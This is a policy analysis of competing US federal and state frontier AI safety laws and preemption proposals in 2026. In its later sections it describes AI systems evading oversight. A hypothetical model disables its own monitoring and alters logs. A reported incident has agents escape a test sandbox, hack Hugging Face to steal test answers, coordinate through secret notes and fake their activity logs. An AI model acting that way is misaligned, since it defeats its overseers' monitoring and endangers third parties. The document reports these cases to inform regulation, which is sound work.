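- They would tell CAISI about a critical safety incident, such as stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, within 15 days. If people were in imminent danger, they would have 24 hours to tell the police or another law enforcement agency.

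Large developers would have two more:

- They would write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, protect model weights and decide whether to release a model or use it internally.
- Twice a year, they would have an independent organisation, licensed by CAISI, check whether they were complying and whether their framework was good enough.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a model that helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

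The second part of the audit is unusual because the auditor would judge the company's safety as well as its paperwork. The auditor would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of both. This standard is sensible, but a company could argue that a very dangerous model meets it because the model might also cure diseases, and two honest auditors could easily disagree about that claim. The draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so the main check on a lenient auditor would be the threat of losing its licence.

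The Commerce Department created CAISI at its own discretion. The draft would establish it by statute and, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. CAISI's technical standards would remain voluntary, but the audits and incident reports would be mandatory, which is the main difference from OpenAI's 2025 proposals.

The US attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation. State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and could then also sue under the federal law, but not while a federal case over the same violation was pending. States have a similar role in enforcing nutrition label rules.

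### A three-year bar on state laws

In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban covers every AI model, including those far too small to fall under the federal safety duties. It exempts generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and rules on what happens once a model is available, including how people use it.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed some of the laws affected. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft doesn't distinguish this from "preempted". The draft would also preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI content. It has no equivalent duty to disclose training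 data. NIST would design a template for describing models and their data, but its use would be voluntary.

The preemption clause, the safety duties and CAISI's statutory basis would all expire three years after the bill became law, unless Congress renewed them. Preemption would take effect at once, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, so these two duties might apply for only two of the three years of preemption.

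The expiry date has advantages. It would push Congress to revisit rules for a fast-changing technology, and states could regulate again if Congress did nothing. But companies might put less effort into duties that would soon expire, and a new auditing industry would have little time to establish itself.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Safety groups liked the duties more than the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a "federal ceiling". The ceiling description is accurate for rules on model development, but states could still have set stricter rules on how people use AI. Carson's group had already begun an advertising campaign against preemption in Representative Trahan's home state of Massachusetts.

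Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft comes fairly close to doing so on frontier safety. It would require audits twice as often as Illinois does, and California's law requires no audits. It falls short on training data, where it would remove a state duty without putting anything binding in its place.

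On 16 June, 203 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, also asked Congress to drop the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Some Massachusetts legislators warned Trahan that the plan could gut consumer protections such as data privacy laws. The draft's exceptions would probably preserve most privacy laws, since these apply to companies generally. A state rule that specifically barred developers from training models on personal data would be much more likely to be preempted.

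The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft as inadequate for the scale of the problem, which left Trahan without the support of her own party's main group on AI. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) that many observers did not expect the draft to get through committee, because some companies and leading House Democrats opposed it.

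Opponents of regulation complained instead that the duties were too heavy. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, but called the draft the best chance so far of significant federal action.

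Obernolte and Trahan wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article for Bloomberg Government, that state efforts reflected "serious work" but that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". This is a good reason for federal rules but a weaker reason to forbid stricter state ones, since risks that cross state lines also give each state an interest in controlling them. They also argued that only a law written by both parties could survive changes of government, but the most important parts of their own draft would expire after three years.

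The sponsors had a better answer to complaints that the draft was too burdensome. Trahan said it would meet the threats from AI "without smothering American innovation", and the thresholds support her claim, because few companies train models large enough to meet them. The sponsors also presented the text as a draft they expected to change, and seven weeks later they had changed it considerably.

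### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with Trahan and the June draft's other four backers as cosponsors. The bill keeps the draft's Commerce-related parts and leaves the rest for other bills. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security, rather than CAISI's director, would write the rules, license the auditors and receive the companies' reports.

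The bill divides developers into three tiers, and those in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | A public safety framework, registration and a yearly compliance audit |
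| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Continuing assessment of whether its safety measures are adequate |

The lowest tier has no revenue threshold, so a laboratory with a frontier model and no sales would have to report incidents, which the June draft would not have required. But the higher tiers would not cover that laboratory even if it spent billions of dollars on research. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model might fall below them as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

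The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks within 180 days. These requirements would address a common criticism of transparency laws, that a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

The most important addition is a power to stop a model. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work as follows:

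1. An auditor who found such a risk at a very large developer would have to notify the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could also act on other information.
2. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to respond and fix the problem. In an emergency, the order could come first.
3. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.
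4. A final order would require written findings and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only by finding again that the danger was present.
5. The company could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington.

A company that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. This bill would let a federal official order a shutdown, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down.

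The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration had already held back some models in 2026. If it did so again for this reason, it would have to follow the bill's deadlines and explain its decision to Congress.

### A narrower preemption clause without an expiry date

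The FRONTIER Act would preempt much less state law than the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. They could still regulate children's safety, their own use of AI, and the businesses and people who use AI systems. California could probably keep its training data law because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

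But neither the new clause nor the federal duties have an expiry date. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. All three already existed, which makes the word "new" in the clause confusing. A state might argue that a duty it imposed in 2025 isn't new. The sponsors clearly meant the clause to cover these laws, but a court would start with the text of the statute.

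A state might also be able to regulate severe risks in ways that the three areas (disclosure, audits and incident reporting) do not cover. For example, it could require developers to build in a way to shut down a model. Under the June draft, such a law would clearly have counted as regulating development.

The change is less clearly an improvement for people who want to sue. The June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies. The FRONTIER Act instead preserves generally applicable laws that "do not target" AI developers. It also bars any state "requirement" in the three areas, and courts often read that word to include duties enforced through damages suits. A developer could argue that a suit over its failure to disclose a catastrophic risk would impose such a requirement. The victim would have a good reply, that negligence law applies to everyone, but the earlier wording would have avoided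 the dispute.

The sponsors also removed the June draft's whistleblower protections, which would have entitled employees punished for reporting violations of federal AI law to reinstatement and double back pay. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considered these the draft's best provision. It pointed out that the bill still lets the public report incidents confidentially, so employees could alert the under secretary but might lose their jobs for it. State whistleblower laws might provide some of the missing protection, since they do not seem to fall within the three preempted areas.

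Several critics of the June draft came to support the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits, had been concerned about the draft but called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Purser cited the narrower preemption and the audits, though AVERI would be expected to favor audits. The consumer group Public Knowledge also backed the bill.

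Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, responded to fears of overregulation by saying that the bill covered "only the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Erin Houchin of Indiana, another Republican sponsor, said in a statement from Trahan's office that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

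### The Senate negotiations

In September, Reuters reported on a Senate draft that might go further. The report, summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who had sponsored the moratorium in the Senate; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not published the draft.

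The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

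A duty of care could be stricter than the House bill's duties to publish, audit and report, because a company could do all three and still design a model carelessly. Ordinary negligence law lets an injured person sue for breach of a duty of care, but a federal statute could leave enforcement entirely to the government. If the statute also blocked state negligence claims, victims could end up worse off than before.

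The senators still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, a focus that might leave out risks such as a model escaping human control. The published account also leaves unclear which state laws the senators would override and for how long. If they chose a ban as broad as the moratorium's, Congress would remove state rules on hiring tools and chatbots in exchange for duties unrelated to either.

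Even so, Cruz had changed his position a good deal since the moratorium, which contained no federal duties for developers. The Senate's rules may have encouraged the change. Unlike the 2025 budget bill, an ordinary bill usually needs some Democratic votes, and Democrats are unlikely to support preemption without safety duties.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with over $50 million in yearly revenue, and more strictly those with over $500 million | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Developers of the most advanced models |
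| Main duties | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, audits twice a year | The same kinds of duties, with a yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment for the largest developers | A duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Power to stop a model | None listed in the sponsors' summary | Emergency orders from the commerce secretary | Power to block releases, with its extent undecided |
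| Who enforces | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | The same, plus the commerce secretary | The federal government, with its exact role undecided |
| State laws preempted | Those specifically regulating the development of any AI model | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | State AI laws, with the scope not reported |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No expiry date | Not reported |
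| Progress | The sponsors replaced its frontier rules with the FRONTIER Act | Referred to House committees in July | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |

### After the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The same deadline applies to any bill the senators produce.

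The House plans of November 2026 would instead set minimum federal standards and keep any stronger state laws. In June, Axios expected that if Democrats won the House, their framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main vehicle for AI legislation.

A floor would address the main objections of Carson and the state legislators, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they have requested since 2025. The difference might be smaller in practice, because the three state frontier laws already accept equivalent federal standards for some duties. But a floor would not address the companies' worry that the next state will require a little more.

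A bill that let every state add to the federal rules would also be hard to enact while Donald Trump is president. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The bill would contradict that recommendation, so its supporters would need to persuade the president or win a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

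### Google's proposed regulator

Google changed its position on frontier safety more than on any other subject in its 2025 filing. In June 2026, it proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. This industry-funded private body would write and enforce binding rules under the supervision of a federal agency. Google modeled it partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

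Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The 10^26 threshold could serve at first, but Google wanted to replace it with a test of whether a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each member would publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a significantly new model, it would confirm to the FARO that it had done so. Outside auditors would review each member once a year, at first checking only whether it had followed its own procedures. Once the FARO had developed technical standards, the auditors could test models against them.

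Google argues that frontier AI moves too fast for "traditional bureaucracy". A private regulator could change its standards more quickly than an agency bound by federal rulemaking procedures, and could pay enough to attract AI experts. These are serious advantages. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary might struggle to hire people who understand the models as well as the companies do.

The companies could end up regulating themselves, because they would fund the FARO and have representatives on its board, alongside independent directors. Much would depend on how willing the supervising agency was to overrule it. Google also wants audit reports to stay confidential and companies to have a chance to fix problems before an auditor finishes the report, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have developers publish redacted versions. Google's test for frontier models covers weapons and cyberattacks but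 not a model's ability to escape its developer's control, which both House texts treat as a catastrophic risk.

Google wrote that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security, but its proposals for frontier AI do not ask Congress to override state laws. It also mentioned that it had supported state bills requiring safety frameworks and incident reports. Taken literally, Google's statements move it from level 4 to level 2 on the five-level scale. It would be at level 3 if a "lead" federal role means that state laws must give way. That reading is quite possible, since Google also wants a "unified framework" for the leading laboratories.

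### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has moved from level 4 to level 3. It still wants preemption, but now alongside mandatory federal duties. Its current position is close to the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits and incident reports. OpenAI also wanted whistleblower protections, which the bill's sponsors removed. Outside scrutiny, which was optional in OpenAI's 2025 proposals, would be compulsory.

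Anthropic didn't ask for preemption in its 2025 filing and has continued to support state legislation, including the Illinois audit law and a bill in Massachusetts, so on this evidence it stays at level 0. When it endorsed SB 53, it said it would prefer a good federal law. It presumably still does, but it has not treated that preference as a reason for states to wait.

OpenAI now supports state bills too, as a temporary measure until Congress acts. The two companies may therefore want the same Illinois law but disagree about whether a federal law should preempt it.

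| Company | Level in its March 2025 filing | Position in 2026 | Level in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | Mandatory federal safety duties that replace state frontier laws | 3 |
| Google | 4 | A federally supervised industry regulator with binding rules, and a "lead" role for the federal government | 2 as worded, possibly 3 |
| Anthropic | 0 | Support for state safety bills | 0 |

The companies may have changed their position partly because their 2025 requests failed. Congress had rejected preemption without safety duties, and three states had passed frontier AI laws that the companies would have to obey. A federal law with similar duties would add little to those requirements and could protect the companies from stricter state laws later. Models had also become more dangerous, and Google cited recent advances in cybersecurity and biology as a reason for new safeguards. Both explanations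 are plausible, and it is unclear from the companies' published proposals which mattered more.

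## What oversight of frontier developers each proposal would leave

By December 2026 three states had frontier safety laws, though only California's had taken effect. The exchange OpenAI proposed in 2025 and the moratorium would both have removed most of the duties in such laws without adding any binding replacement. The executive order leaves the duties in force, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would replace them with federal ones. How much the public would lose depends on how much the state duties achieve. California's were first seriously tested in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

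### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have begun to. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before counts as large and has extra duties. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the main requirements:

- A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risk. It must review the framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days.
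- Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page adds that a company may set another reasonable schedule.
- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, tell the Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, and refrain from lying about catastrophic risk.

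Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it has published, and the California attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes promises that companies used to make voluntarily enforceable. But the law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

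A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The definition covers four situations:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
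2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these can apply to a near miss. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires an incident report to give only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the summary at the head of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that officials may still share them with the legislature, the governor and the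 federal government.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The protection now mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

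### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She had objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act close to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowers the fines. Fines are now capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

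New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a fifth of the time California allows. It also gave its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, broad power to write more detailed rules without a new law. An office in that department may accept federal rules in place of the state's own incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

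Illinois passed the only other frontier safety law of 2026, and its main addition is a yearly outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit and framework requirements start a year after the rest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that developers must give employees confidential channels for raising safety concerns. The table's deadline and recipients for incident reports come from Particle's *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits of Frontier AI*, a news summary of the bill.

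| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
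| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | For some employees | No | Yes |

### Kept, replaced or lost

In the next table, a duty is "lost" if states could no longer enforce it and no binding federal duty would have a similar effect. The moratorium column covers the version the House passed, and the column for OpenAI's exchange applies to companies that take part.

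| State duty or power | No preemption | OpenAI's exchange | Moratorium | Executive order | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept | Replaced | Replaced or lost |
| Report on each new model | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept | Replaced | Replaced or lost |
| Incident reports | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept | Replaced | Replaced or lost |
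| Outside audit (Illinois) | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept | Replaced | Replaced or lost |
| Whistleblower protection in frontier laws | Kept | Unclear | Probably lost | Kept | Replaced | Unclear |
| Fines for breaking these duties | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept | Replaced | Replaced or lost |
| States' power to add stricter duties | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept | Lost for three years | Probably lost |
| Lawsuits by injured people | Kept | Unclear | Probably kept | Kept | Kept | Unclear |

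OpenAI's proposed exchange and the moratorium would apparently have left almost the same oversight of frontier developers, except that a developer that stayed out of OpenAI's programme would still have had all its state duties. Under Senator Cruz's later versions of the moratorium, California could probably have kept its law by turning down the new broadband money.

The executive order is marked "kept" in every row because nothing in it cancels a state law. If a court did strike down SB 53, California's duties would end, and the order creates no federal duty to replace them.

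Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, companies would face stricter audits than in Illinois but would have 15 days to report most incidents, which would replace the 72-hour deadlines. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* calls the proposed regime arguably stronger than the state laws, but notes that it relies on private audits after training and gives no agency the power to block a model's release.

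Parts of the Senate column are guesses because the negotiators have published no text. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This could be tougher than SB 53, which lets a company write its own framework. But SB 53 requires the company to publish that framework, while the proof might go only to the secretary.

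### An incident in a developer's own tests

Suppose on 1 March 2028 a large developer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model on ordinary programming tasks. Engineers find that the model has switched off part of the system that monitors it and altered the logs to hide this. The model has harmed nobody, but the company concludes that it poses a materially greater catastrophic risk. All three state laws are fully in force by then. For each proposal, assume it took effect early enough to apply.

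| Proposal | Who must be told | By when | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preemption | California's Office of Emergency Services, and officials in New York and Illinois if their laws reach the model | 16 March in California, 4 March in the other two | State attorneys general, if the company reports late or has broken its own framework |
| OpenAI's exchange | Nobody, if the company takes part | No deadline | CAISI, with the company's cooperation |
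| Moratorium | Nobody | No deadline | Almost nobody, since there is no victim to sue |
| Executive order | As with no preemption | As with no preemption | As with no preemption, unless a court has blocked the state law |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | CAISI | 16 March | The US attorney general and participating state ones, if the company breaks a federal duty, and the auditor at the next review |
| Senate draft | Undecided | Undecided | The commerce secretary, who could ask for proof of reasonable precautions, and whoever gains the power to block a release |

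The New York entry is doubtful because the RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act may not cover a model that only engineers in San Francisco have used. In that case, only California would be certain to receive a report of the incident, and the developer would have until California's longer deadline to file it.

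A company under OpenAI's exchange or the moratorium might well call CAISI the same day, since it would want help and a good relationship with the agency. But it would decide when to call and how much to reveal, and it would have some reason to wait if it were about to release a profitable model or raise money.

Most of the proposals also give officials little power to act after the report. Neither SB 53 nor the Obernolte–Trahan draft lets any official order the company to stop using the model. The senators' proposal includes a power to block releases, but that might not help here because the company is using the model internally and hasn't tried to release it. The FRONTIER Act handles this case best because its emergency orders can cover internal use, though only if the catastrophic risk is imminent.

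### How SB 53 worked in the summer of 2026

A similar incident had already happened during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI in June and July 2026. The company's AI agents exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave one another secret notes, and 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs.

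The state says SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". That reading is open to question, because the agents deceived the company and a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test designed to provoke faked logs. But the state would also have had to show that the deception revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is hard to do for an attack that killed and injured nobody.

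The public learned about the hack from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had invited. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or response. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. It also didn't cover a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. That incident became public only when Reuters reported it in September.

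The Office of Emergency Services has opened an online portal for reports but doesn't appear to have published a count, so the number of reports from companies is unknown. Its first yearly summary, with the companies' names removed, is due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

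Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the hack. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress at the time, so he had an interest in saying this, but SB 1047 did define incidents more broadly than SB 53 and would have required audits. OpenAI seems to have agreed that SB 53 was too weak, since by late August it had asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

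California had other ways to act. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Members of Congress had also demanded records from the company, "to little avail", according to Mission Local. Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

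The suit matters for preemption because a state can often bring a claim that a company misled the public under a general consumer protection law. Nearly every proposal would spare such laws, or was at least meant to. If Bonta can win on that basis, states would keep a useful power even under the moratorium. But that power would be harder to use without a published framework to compare with what the company did.

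### The case for preemption without a federal standard

The risks from a frontier model cross state lines. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon in California could cause deaths in Ohio, and someone who stole a model's weights would probably be abroad. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local after the hack that he didn't regret doing so, because "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level".

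States are also poorly equipped to judge what companies tell them. In California, companies send incident reports to an office known mainly for handling wildfires and earthquakes. New York's financial regulator has more relevant experience because it has long required banks to report cyberattacks, also within 72 hours. But neither office has federal agencies' classified information about weapons or foreign spies. A one-page incident report may be of little use to an official who cannot tell a serious loss of control from a software fault.

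Supporters can add that little oversight would be lost in practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state proposals failed, while the modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. If companies already published frameworks and tested for dangerous capabilities before SB 53, they might continue without it. Federal testing would also remain. Days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call.

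Courts and foreign regulators would still provide some oversight. Under most of the proposals, people injured by a model could still sue for negligence, and the damages after a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. They have to comply if they want European customers, even if Congress preempts state laws.

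This argument is strongest on how little SB 53 has added so far. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, the public would probably have learned as much about the Hugging Face hack, since OpenAI disclosed it without being required to. But the same evidence weakens the reason for removing the law, because if SB 53 mostly requires what companies already do, complying adds little burden.

The points about geography and expertise support federal rules, but preemption without a federal standard would provide none. Khanna wants a federal institute with power to regulate how companies train models. The libertarian Cato Institute makes a similar unsupported inference from the other direction. After Senator Cantwell released a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October 2026, Londono (2026) replied for Cato in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and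 industry, but only if it preempted state law, because a patchwork of state laws is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This argument supports adding preemption to a federal framework, but doesn't show that preemption alone would be worth having.

Barring state regulation also doesn't give federal officials more expertise. They can already test models and share intelligence while SB 53 is in force, and California may forward its incident reports to them. If state officials can't interpret a report, forwarding it is a better remedy than preemption that would leave nobody receiving reports.

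### The case against it

A company can drop a voluntary duty when it becomes inconvenient, as the events of 2026 show. OpenAI chose which 18 days the investigators could study and which questions they could ask, and it didn't disclose the German incident until reporters found it. It may have had good reasons for some of these choices, such as protecting its security, but outsiders can't tell because no one had the power to require more. Publishing a framework was already common practice before SB 53, but not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, according to the findings that Cal OES cites for the law.

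Liability has a different weakness because it applies only once someone has been harmed. In the invented example, nobody has grounds to sue the company even though its model is very dangerous. The damages from a real catastrophe could far exceed what the company could pay, so the threat of paying them deters less than it should. Suing is also difficult when the cause lies inside a model that only the developer can examine. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat drafted a bill in October 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages from developers, which suggests that at least some legislators think existing law is inadequate.

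The European rules would make up for less of the lost state oversight than they seem to. An incident report under the AI Act goes to officials in Brussels, who have no duty to protect Americans. The Act applies to models that companies offer in Europe, so a developer could release a model in the United States first, or use it only internally. There is also little evidence that companies follow one jurisdiction's rules everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine reasons that the three state laws have created a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers operate nationwide. This is plausible for published frameworks, which people in every state can read. But incident reports are confidential and go only to the states that require them, so a report filed in California doesn't inform anyone in Texas.

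The objection that Congress would lose its reason to act is harder to test, because Congress never passed the moratorium. The history since then mostly supports the objection. The main federal bills drew heavily on the state laws. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that Representative Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a preemption bill before persuading Trahan. If the moratorium had already passed, he would have had little reason to seek a Democrat's support.

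But Congress faced pressures other than state laws. According to the institute, Trahan wrote that she was moved by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Dangerous models and public alarm would have existed under a moratorium too, and might have been enough to produce a federal law. Yet in 2026 Congress faced both of those, plus three state laws and a series of AI break-ins, and still doesn't appear to have passed a frontier safety law by early December. It is hard to see why it would have moved faster without the state laws.

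States can also correct their mistakes, and this ability may be the most valuable thing lost under preemption without a standard. Within eight months of SB 53 taking effect, its definition of an incident proved too narrow. California can widen it, and OpenAI has asked for a stronger law. New York's regulator can write more precise rules before it receives its first reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Under the House's moratorium, legislators who watched the Hugging Face hearing could not have enforced a better rule until 2035 unless Congress acted sooner.
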